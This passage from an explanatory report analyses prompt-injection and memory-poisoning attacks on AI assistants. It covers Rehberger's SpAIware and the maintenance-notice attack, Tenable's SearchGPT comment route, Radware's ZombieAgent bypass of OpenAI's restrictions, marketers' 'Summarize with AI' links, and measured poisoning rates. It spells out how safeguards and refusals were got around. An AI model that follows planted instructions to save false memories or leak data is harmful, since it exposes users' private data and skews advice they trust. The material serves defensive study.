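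They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, for 160 pairs. They left out the travel environment because the small model kept getting stuck in long loops. Their adaptive attack presented the hostile action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the rules. They ran everything three times.

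| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without / with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% / 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one overall. On Slack, it succeeded in five of 120 trials (4.2%), compared with 13 for the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording, meant to seem harmless to the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. If so, the low success rate is partly due to a weak attack. The office tasks don't test Progent's security, because the agent ignored the planted instructions there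 even without a defence.

The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the same text and the model's randomness turned down, so the similarity doesn't show that Progent would resist other attacks. The test also used a single template written by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a search that kept improving the text. The two sets of results cannot show that restricting actions works better than detecting hostile text, and Narisetty and colleagues call the contrast suggestive.

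Progent reduced the share of completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. These drawbacks were much larger than Shi and colleagues had found with GPT-4o. A more capable model would probably write rules that block legitimate work less often.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take. The planted address is such an attack, because Dana has authorised her assistant to send the report and the attacker supplies only the destination.

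## False memories planted in ChatGPT

False text in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation until somebody deletes it, whereas the planted address harms Dana only once, when her assistant sends the report. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote *Trust No AI*, demonstrated this on ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI added a memory feature. He described the attacks on his blog, Embrace The Red, beginning in May with *ChatGPT*.

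ChatGPT saved a memory by calling a tool named "bio", either because the user asked it to remember something or because the model judged a detail worth keeping. OpenAI turned the feature on by default. In each later chat, the application added the saved entries to the end of the system prompt. Rehberger's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, on Embrace The Red, reproduces some entries from 2025. Each has a number, a date and a sentence about the user, such as where he lives, but no record of where the sentence came from.

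Placing saved memories in the system prompt helps an attacker, because OpenAI's researchers have trained models to give the system prompt more weight than documents and web pages, as Wallace and colleagues described. A sentence in a stranger's document should get the least weight when ChatGPT first reads it, but once ChatGPT has saved it, the sentence appears in the system prompt with OpenAI's own instructions. OpenAI may, however, have trained the model to treat saved entries more cautiously than the rest of the system prompt.

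### False facts from a shared document

Rehberger's first demonstration used a Google document containing a list of statements and a request to remember them. When the user referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and recalled them in the next conversation. A "Memory updated" notice appeared above the reply, and the user could click on it to read what ChatGPT had saved. She could then delete the false entries one by one, clear the whole memory or turn the feature off.

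Users had to notice the false memories before they could delete them, and the notification appeared only in the chat where the attack happened. In one attempt, Rehberger planted dozens of memories. He also found that injected text could erase all of a user's existing memories, which deleting false entries does not restore.

Text in an uploaded image worked too, but text on a web page did not at first. ChatGPT read the page but refused to call the memory tool. Rehberger got past the refusal by changing the wording, either combining the memory request with a request for a different tool or delaying it until a later message. Both methods were unreliable, but neither would ever have worked if OpenAI's code blocked tools after ChatGPT had opened a web page, which Rehberger had considered possible. OpenAI had apparently made the model more likely to refuse instructions in web pages, but not in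 documents or images.

### A maintenance notice in every chat

In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory instead of a fact. The saved entry falsely recorded that the user liked to have every question answered with a notice that ChatGPT was under maintenance. ChatGPT then answered everything with that notice, in that chat and in every new one.

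The attack combines all three threats. A web page or document uses prompt injection to make the model call the memory tool. The poisoned memory persists, so the user only has to open the hostile page once. That user can then no longer use the assistant, which is a denial of service. Unlike an attack with enormous prompts, this one uses almost no computation. A limit on tokens or spending would not detect it, because the replies are short and the service works normally for everybody else.

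The user saw the "Memory updated" notice once, followed by what looked like an ordinary outage. She could recover by deleting the entry in her settings or by turning memory off. But someone who believes the outage is real will probably wait for OpenAI to finish its maintenance.

This entry would be hard to catch with a filter on saved text, because people legitimately save preferences about how ChatGPT should reply. Researchers at the security company Tenable, for example, used a saved preference for emojis in one of their tests.

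### SpAIware: a saved instruction to leak every conversation

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger then combined a planted memory with a data leak in ChatGPT's macOS app. A hostile website made ChatGPT save an instruction to add an image to each reply, with the user's text in the image's address. Loading the image sent the text to the attacker's server, as in EchoLeak. The leak continued in every new chat and also included ChatGPT's replies. Because the image could be invisible, the user's best chance of spotting the attack was the "Memory updated" notice.

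Rehberger had told OpenAI in April 2023 that data could leak through images. Microsoft, which had the same problem in Bing Chat, blocked such leaks that May, as he recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI introduced a partial fix in December, a check called "url_safe" that told the app whether an address was safe to display. The check worked only if the app called it, which the web version did but the iPhone app did not. In 2024, the macOS and Android apps did not call it either.

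Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration of the whole attack in June 2024. The original hostile text stopped working in July, but he found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September with version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack publicly on 20 September.

The fix stopped the app from sending data out through images, but websites and documents could still write memories, as Rehberger said at the time. A user who had already been attacked had to update the app and also delete the planted entry. Updating alone left the instruction in the user's account, where it could leak data again if an attacker found another way past the link check.

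In October 2024 Rehberger reported several gaps in the url_safe check, some of which still worked in 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, the check approved a Microsoft storage domain where anyone could open an account and read the access logs. He could use that domain to extract a user's saved memories and recent messages.

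Rehberger also showed that an attacker could compromise ChatGPT first and decide later what harm to do. In Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, he connected several compromised copies of ChatGPT to a central server that gave them new instructions over time, much as criminals control networks of hijacked computers.

### A safety issue or a security vulnerability?

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability, and he wrote that he would like to understand why. The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, may explain the decision. On Bugcrowd, the platform that handles the reports, OpenAI described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to submit them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. The programme also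 excluded problems with the content of prompts and replies unless they had a further, verifiable effect on the security of a service it covered. TechTarget quoted the same rules when the programme began.

On this reading, ChatGPT's code worked correctly. The user asked ChatGPT to read the document, and the memory tool saved what the model passed to it. The model mistakenly treated the document's request as the user's, and an engineer cannot correct that by changing a line of code.

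Rehberger argued that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's memories and of all her later conversations, because an outsider could add or erase memories in her account. He proposed remedies that ordinary code could enforce. ChatGPT could stop calling tools automatically once untrusted content was in the chat, ask the user before deleting all her memories, and limit how many it saved at once.

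Those remedies are a good answer to the claim that such problems cannot be directly fixed. OpenAI could have restricted what the model could do after a misjudgment, even though it could not patch the model's judgment. The report also seems to meet the exception in OpenAI's rules, since anyone testing the attack could verify the false entries in the account's settings. In September, OpenAI closed the leak, which it accepted as a vulnerability, but did not change how ChatGPT writes memories.

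OpenAI has since become more willing to accept such reports. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate bounty for safety problems, including some that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Rehberger's web-page attack would probably have been too unreliable to qualify. His Google document might have qualified if OpenAI counted ChatGPT's memory tool as agentic and a false memory as harmful.

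### Tenable: a comment that reached memory through a second model

Tenable reported another way to attack ChatGPT's memory to OpenAI in December 2024 and described it publicly in *HackedGPT* in November 2025. ChatGPT opened web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. This resembles the quarantined model in Willison's design, except that ChatGPT then processed SearchGPT's answer as part of the conversation.

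The researchers posted hostile instructions in the comments under a blog post. When a user asked for a summary of the post, SearchGPT followed them and ended its answer with further instructions addressed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed those and saved a memory telling it to leak private information in every reply. The researchers got the data out through Bing redirect links, which the url_safe check always approved. The attacker did not need to own a website, because many blogs and news sites let any visitor post a comment.

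A display fault in ChatGPT's website could hide the instructions from the user, although the "Memory updated" notice still appeared when Tenable planted a memory. SearchGPT's isolation protected the user's memories from SearchGPT itself, but to make the isolation complete, OpenAI would also have had to restrict what SearchGPT could pass back, for instance by removing anything that reads like an instruction. That would be difficult because a summary can contain almost any text.

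Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* rates the problem as medium severity and lists no fix. Its timeline records six requests to OpenAI for a status update between January and March 2025, and no replies. By November, OpenAI had fixed some of the seven flaws and techniques that Tenable described, but several demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5. Tenable labels its memory demonstration as ChatGPT 4o only, so the evidence that this attack worked on the newer model is weaker.

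### ZombieAgent: getting around the separation of memory and mail

By September 2025, OpenAI had added two restrictions of the kind Rehberger had asked for. The first stopped ChatGPT from using memory in the same chat as a connector, which links it to an outside service such as Gmail. The second stopped it from opening web addresses that an attacker had planted in memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got around both.

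The first restriction stopped ChatGPT from writing to memory after reading mail, but it could still read memory and then open mail. It could also change its memory when a file shared by the user contained instructions to do so. Radware's attack therefore began with a file that the victim had to share with ChatGPT once. The file planted two rules in memory. One required ChatGPT to find an email from the attacker before answering each message, and to carry out the instructions in it. The other required it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

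In every later chat, ChatGPT read its memory, opened the attacker's email and leaked the data before answering the user. The web addresses were in the email, so the restriction on addresses in memory did not apply. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address it had been given. Radware got around this restriction by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit, so that ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, as in ShadowLeak, and the user could not stop them.

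The attacker could presumably change his instructions by sending another email, much as Rehberger did through his central server. Radware does not explain how the second planted rule would work in a chat where ChatGPT had already opened Gmail, since OpenAI's restriction should then have blocked any new memory.

Radware also altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack does not need Gmail or a web address. It works if the false information is still in memory when the user asks about her health, and controls on outgoing data cannot prevent the attack.

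Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced them four days later. OpenAI issued a fix on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings in January 2026. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes what OpenAI changed. OpenAI may have stopped files from writing memories or only blocked the letter-by-letter leak.

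### What OpenAI has changed and what remains possible

OpenAI has made leaks through web addresses much harder. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. This check would have stopped SpAIware, because an address containing Dana's latest message would be new, and ChatGPT would look for another source or show her a warning.

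Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An attacker could still spell out data if the crawler had already recorded 36 suitable addresses, one for each letter and digit. He suggests preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make spelling out words harder. He also warns that OpenAI's developers might forget to apply the check in a new product, which is how SpAIware became possible on macOS.

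OpenAI now accepts that some injections will succeed and tries to limit their effects. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing a "source", through which the attacker influences the model, and a "sink", an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. Memory can be both, because saving a false entry is a harmful action and the entry then influences the model in later chats. The main safeguard it describes checks for information going to a third party, so it would not catch a false medical history or a maintenance notice.

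The same gap exists in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables or limits many of ChatGPT's connections to the web and outside services. OpenAI created it for people at higher risk and, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, has since offered it much more widely. OpenAI states in *Lockdown Mode* that the setting does not change memory and that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

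OpenAI does not claim in any of these documents to have stopped untrusted content from writing memories. Rehberger confirmed in 2025 that injected text could still trigger the memory tool without the user's consent, and Radware planted its rules through a shared file later that year. Newer models may resist such text better, but these demonstrations do not show how often an attack would succeed against them.

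ChatGPT's memory has also changed. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an improved version that continually updates a summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, saved files and connected services such as Gmail. A stranger's email could therefore influence a later answer even if it contains no instruction to remember anything. None of the attacks above worked this way, and OpenAI does not explain on the page how it keeps hostile email out of memory.

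Users can inspect more than they could in 2025, when Rehberger found that ChatGPT kept a profile of each user that the user could not view or edit. They can now correct the summary, and ChatGPT may list a reply's sources beneath it. OpenAI warns that both the summary and the list may be incomplete.

Completely removing a false statement can take more work than it did in 2024, when deleting one saved entry was enough. The user may now have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chat and any file that contained it, and disconnect the service it came from. Turning memory off and on again may not help, because ChatGPT can create new memories from the chats that remain. If ChatGPT answers normally in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off but gives a maintenance notice everywhere else, the cause is probably in its memory.

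## “Summarize with AI” links that write to an assistant's memory

Rehberger, Tenable and Radware tested ChatGPT by planting false memories in it. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories in the assistants of people who read their websites and emails, so that the assistants would later recommend those businesses. Microsoft named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The businesses mostly used a button beside an article, typically labelled "Summarize with AI".

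### What the button does

A link can open most major assistants with a prompt already filled in, much as it can open a search engine with a search filled in. Microsoft lists such links for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

Suppose Dana is reading an article about planning warehouse space on a software company's website. She clicks the "Summarize with AI" button, and her assistant opens with a message already in the chat box. The message contains instructions to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source on warehouse software. Dana gets her summary, and the application may also save the note about the company. If it does, then when she asks a month later which warehouse system her employer should buy, the application puts that note into the prompt next to her saved preference for short answers.

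Whether Dana can stop this depends on the product. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* reports that ChatGPT's website submitted the text in the link as soon as the link opened. Oasis Security found that Claude's website waited for the user to press Enter, although an attacker could hide part of the message from view. Oasis later found that a link to Claude's desktop app submitted the message automatically.

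### Why marking outside content does not help

Spotlighting and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy guard against text from documents and web pages, but neither helps here because the company's text arrives as the user's message. The application has no reason to mark that text as untrusted, and even a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly will treat the company's request as if it came from Dana. CaMeL would have the same problem, since it also trusts the user's request.

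*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning, includes defensive instructions that would fail in the same way. They allow the model to save a memory only if the user's own typed message explicitly requests it, and require it to ignore any such request in an uploaded document, even one phrased as if the user had written it. This rule is sensible against the shared document in Rehberger's first demonstration, but a pre-filled link would probably satisfy it, because the model receives the same tokens whether Dana typed them or a link supplied them.

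The application can detect when a prompt came from a link, because its code copies the text out of the web address. Developers could treat that text as untrusted, or disable the memory tool until the user has typed something herself. They could also show Dana the proposed note and ask whether to keep it. She could answer that more easily than a question about the planted address in the meeting notes, because she knows whether she meant to endorse a software company. These restrictions would inconvenience users little, since anyone who wants the assistant to remember a site can type the request.

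### A marketing method with its own software

The idea became popular among marketers before security researchers wrote about it. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, proposed the buttons in June 2025 as a remedy for falling traffic from Google. He named the method CiteMET, for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable", and gave away a link generator and a WordPress plugin. He compared it to building an email list. He suggested that a shop could run a campaign before Black Friday, using newsletters, product pages and QR codes on television, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the customers asked what to buy.

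Many of his sample buttons ask an assistant to do things that don't affect its memory, such as adapting a recipe or comparing a product with its rivals. But most of the samples for his own site combine a request for a summary with a request to remember or cite the site in future.

LLMrefs, a company that tracks how brands rank in AI answers, maintains a ready-made package for adding the buttons. In *citemet*, the company advertises the package as a way to build a brand's presence in "AI conversation memory". Its guide, *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, tells publishers to follow the request for a summary with a request to remember the brand as an expert or authoritative source. Microsoft traced the practice it had observed to this package and to Yesilyurt's link generator.

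### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts intended to plant a promotional memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft reproduces describe a site as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store, with product features and selling points.

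Every prompt contained an instruction to make the effect last, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". This may only reflect how Microsoft's team selected the prompts, although Microsoft presents it as a pattern in the data. The team would not have counted a link containing only a request for a summary as an attempt to influence memory.

The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not how many emails contained them or how many people clicked. It probably misses many companies, because the buttons are mainly on web pages and Microsoft looked at links in email. According to Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, hundreds of bloggers have tried AI buttons of some kind, though not all of these include an instruction to save a memory.

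Microsoft also did not measure how often the prompts worked. It demonstrated the method with a fictitious productivity site, which then appeared among the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. For the real prompts, it says only that the effect varied between assistants and changed over time. In its hypothetical opening example, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", but only the attempts to plant memories were real.

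Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about such links. Its searches for finding them run in one of those products, Defender for Office 365. But it also makes Copilot, one of the assistants the links can open, so publicising the problem was not entirely in its interest.

### From a click to a purchase

A company gains from a planted memory only if a reader clicks the button, the application saves the note, the note changes a later answer, and the reader then acts on that answer. Other researchers have run experiments to measure how often assistants save and use planted notes. Some evidence exists on the first and last steps, but none of it comes from planted memories.

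Casey Markee, who advises food bloggers and wrote the Search Engine Land article, gives click counts for the blog Leite's Culinaria. Readers clicked the ingredient substitutions button 5,416 times and the summary button 745 times. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next. However, the site had also added written summaries to some of its pages, and ChatGPT's growth may explain much of the increase. Markee credits the written summaries with most of the site's gains in Google search and says there is no evidence that the buttons alone improve rankings or citations.

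*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) compares people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing. It found that a recommendation shifted behaviour two to three times as much as a passing mention of a brand. This suggests that companies would benefit if a saved note turned a mention into a recommendation. However, the study did not test planted memories, and it comes from Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement.

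Any effect is probably limited to people who click the link. A writer for Search Engine Journal tried to reproduce the effect on a ChatGPT account whose memory did not contain the site, and the site did not appear as a source. This was one informal test, but the result is consistent with each account having its own memory.

### Attack, advertising or search optimisation?

Microsoft treats the practice as an attack and compares it to adware, which installs itself on a person's computer and keeps showing advertisements. The planted note also persists and repeatedly promotes a brand without the user's informed consent. Malicious attackers can use the same kind of link. SearchLeak, the later attack on Copilot, began with such a link. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) mentions another attack, Reprompt, that used the same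 part of the link's address.

A promotional note might also help other attackers. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that treats a site as trusted may also trust what strangers post there. Tenable had already used a blog comment to plant a memory in ChatGPT without such a note. Microsoft does not test whether a "trusted source" note would make this easier.

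Yesilyurt calls his method "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the common practice of making a site more prominent in search results. He argues that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that the buttons simply let publishers influence how assistants present their work.

Markee argues more carefully that the user can read, edit or ignore the prompt, and that the memory affects only her own assistant. He compares this to bookmarking a page, and reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that a site hides from the user. One prompt he considers acceptable, from a recipe for air-fryer cod, contains requests to provide a summary and to associate the blog with expertise in such recipes for future reference. It closely resembles the prompts that Microsoft counted as poisoning.

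Markee is right that the instruction can usually be seen. Dana could see it by holding her pointer over the button and reading a long web address, or afterwards in the chat, where it appears as her own message. But his argument requires her to see the text before the assistant acts on it, and in Tenable's test ChatGPT acted without waiting. The comparison with bookmarks also fails when she asks which software to buy, because a saved note may change the assistant's advice in a way that a bookmark doesn't change a search engine's.

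The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* treats the planted notes as advertising, which fits the companies' purpose. But readers can usually tell that an ordinary advertisement comes from the seller. If Dana's assistant recommends the warehouse software because of a link she clicked and forgot, she will mistake the recommendation for the assistant's own assessment.

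Disclosure settles most of this disagreement. Before Microsoft's report, Search Engine Journal objected that readers could not tell from the button that it would write to their ChatGPT memory, and said the practice could be called a nudge only if the publisher disclosed it. Some blogs use buttons labelled "Remember this site". A reader who clicks one has asked for the memory, even if the publisher hopes to profit from it. The same request behind a button that offers only a summary is memory poisoning, because the reader agreed only to the summary. It is still memory poisoning when the company is a legitimate business, though the likely harm is smaller than that of a false bank account.

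The stakes also depend on the subject. A biased choice of cod recipe hardly matters, but several of the prompts Microsoft found promoted health or financial sites. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* notes that honest competitors can lose too. Markee expects that assistants may start ignoring such requests if every site adopts the method.

### What Microsoft and others have done

Microsoft says that Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates user instructions from external content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. It also monitors for new attacks. Filtering could catch a pre-filled request to remember a company, but separating external content would help only if Copilot treated the text of a link as external. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, but it does not specify which of these measures was responsible.

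Microsoft advises users to check where a button leads before clicking, and to review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal a planted note, but it is a weak check, as Copilot's citations were in EchoLeak, because the model still has the note in its prompt when it explains the recommendation.

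Companies can search their email, Teams messages and click records for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". These searches can show that an employee clicked a link, but not that the assistant saved anything. Microsoft's published searches also cover only some assistants, because they look for particular assistants' names in the web domain. They would miss the links to Google's AI Mode, a chat feature within Google Search, that are among Yesilyurt's examples.

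OpenAI's link check of January 2026 covers addresses that ChatGPT opens, so it does not solve the problem of links that open ChatGPT. Google's spam policies prohibit attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land dates that wording to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. The rule could plausibly apply to promotional links that open AI Mode, but it does not cover the memories of ChatGPT or Copilot.

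The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Its AI-generated summary gives the number of companies as more than 50, which appears to be the number of prompts.

A later study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), measured a related practice, in which site owners place instructions in the web page itself. It confirmed such instructions on thousands of pages and found that most came from a small set of recurring templates. This suggests that people who write instructions for AI systems often copy one another's wording, and packages like CiteMET make copying even easier. The study did not count buttons that open an assistant, so it cannot show whether the practice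 Microsoft found has grown.

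## Experiments on memory poisoning and on defences against it

Microsoft counted companies' attempts to plant memories but did not measure how often a planted memory changed an assistant's advice. Other researchers have measured this in controlled tests, where they can read an assistant's memory after an attack and see what the assistant does in later sessions.

Early tests assumed the attacker had a lot of access. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, hijacked an agent's actions with a planted memory, but the attacker had to be able to write directly to the agent's memory store. MINJA, a later attack, required the attacker to plant memories by talking to the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) call both assumptions impractical in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. A stranger who can only email the user, for example, can do neither. In most newer tests, the attacker controls only something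 the assistant reads, such as an email, a document or a web page.

### Memory as an update and a retrieval

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations. Before session t, the application retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ),

and after the session it updates the memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

Here xₜ is the user's request, and Mₜ₋₁ is everything in memory at the end of the previous session. The search ρ (rho) picks out entries, and cₜ is the text it adds to the prompt. The session record τₜ (tau) contains the request, the tool calls, their results and the answer. U is whatever the memory system does with that record, such as extracting facts or writing a summary. Memory starts empty, so M₀ = ∅.

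The attacker acts once, in session t₀, by appending a text p to a tool result o. For Dana, t₀ is the Monday when she asks about deliveries, and p is the paragraph about the supplier's new bank account. U saves the account number. Three weeks later she asks about a payment, and ρ returns the number as part of cₜ. Yang and colleagues set ψ(τₜ) = 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's objective in session t, and 0 otherwise. The average of ψ over all sessions after t₀ is the share of later tasks that the attack affects.

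For the attack to work, the application must write the false memory and later retrieve it, and the model must then act on it. The chance of all three is

P(attack) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved),

where the bar means "given". If each chance is 80%, the attack succeeds about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The same multiplication can be applied to measured rates. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent with the memory system A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 89.84% of later tasks and acted on it in 23.39% of those. The attack therefore affected about 21% of later tasks (0.8984 × 0.2339). The retrieval rate includes runs in which the write failed, so it already combines the first two factors.

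### Six models and 700 poisoned documents

*Hidden in Memory*, from May 2026, measured each stage separately. It assumes an attacker who controls one document that the user gives the assistant, but who doesn't know what is in memory or what the user will ask later. The team sought a single template that would work with any document and any false memory. They used one language model to generate wordings, tested these on batches of documents, and used a second model to generate possible reasons why some wordings had failed. They also reworded the false memories so that their vectors were closer to those of questions the user was likely to ask, which increases the chance of retrieval.

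The test set paired 700 documents, including news articles, patents, code and legal filings, with false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it concerned an agent's actions, such as how to handle files. A write counted as successful only if a language model judged that the saved entry had the attacker's intended meaning.

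For the later stages, the team mixed planted memories with harmless ones in a store and started a new session without the document. Half of the requests were related to the planted memory, and the table gives the rates for those. The models saved memories with their own tool, as ChatGPT does, and a separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Preferences: written | Retrieved | Used | Agent actions: written | Retrieved | Used |
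|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The write rate can be a poor predictor of how often the whole attack succeeds. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and Kimi K2.6 saved 95.0%, but Kimi was much more likely to follow one in its prompt. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for Kimi. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few false memories about agent actions, but it acted on 60% of those that reached its prompt. Its protection therefore came mainly from rarely saving false memories, and it would be much more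 exposed to one planted by another route.

These products are estimates, because the team measured the stages in separate tests. For GPT-5.4 and agent actions, the product is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 79%, but the study's end-to-end rates range from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions and from 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and beliefs. Separate averages cannot show whether the memories easiest to plant are also the ones that models tend to ignore.

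When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for preferences and 5% for agent actions, mostly because the application seldom retrieved that memory. Dana's false bank account, for example, would do little harm while she was asking about delivery dates.

Some applications leave saving to a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards. In this study, that program saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the hostile document could affect memory only through the reply. Write rates for preferences then ranged from 13.6% for Sonnet 4.6 to 86.4% for DeepSeek. Using a different model to save memories might have lowered these rates further. The study used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which saved the most false memories in a comparison of five models, at 63.8% against 24.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

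GPT-5.5's write rate of 99.8% also fell when the team tested it with the instructions and document format of a Claude or Gemini application, so that figure applies to the model in one particular setup.

The team also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The team chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures show that such attacks carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new one would work.

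### The same attack on five memory systems

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They joined tasks from AgentDojo into 93 runs of three to 35 tasks, started a new session for each task, and placed hostile text in one tool result during the first task. A language model then used feedback from trial runs to improve the text for each memory system. The table gives the results with the improved text.

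| Memory system and what it stores | Written | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti (a graph of things and their relations) | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta (layers of memory, with a core always in the prompt) | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
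| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora (facts linked to the original sessions) | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti saved the hostile text in every run but had the lowest share of affected tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, it had stored the text word for word, but its search returns short facts about relations, and the hostile text was not among them.

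Mem0 uses a language model to extract the facts worth keeping from each session. This extraction sometimes removed the hostile text, but it is not a dependable protection. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed text to survive extraction and rewriting, and report success rates of up to 95%.

Improving the text raised the share of affected tasks in all five systems. With Letta, the share rose from 15.3% to 46.3%, mainly because the agent became much more likely to act on the text after retrieving it.

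A planted memory can also spread. An agent that retrieves the hostile text and acts on it may save a record of the action that includes the text. Of the later tasks that retrieved hostile text with A-MEM, 63% retrieved a copy made after the original session.

The attack affects a smaller share of tasks when the memory already holds many harmless conversations. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with about 50 such conversations in memory, in longer runs that mixed several kinds of work. The share of affected tasks fell to zero with Letta and to 5.3% with Memora. The attack still affected at least one task in 45% of the Memora runs, because each run included many tasks it could affect.

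### Eager saving and automatic retrieval

Letting an agent save more and load its memories automatically can make it more helpful, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that these choices also make the agent easier to poison. They compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save and condenses its memory more often. It also puts saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads them only when the model calls a search tool.

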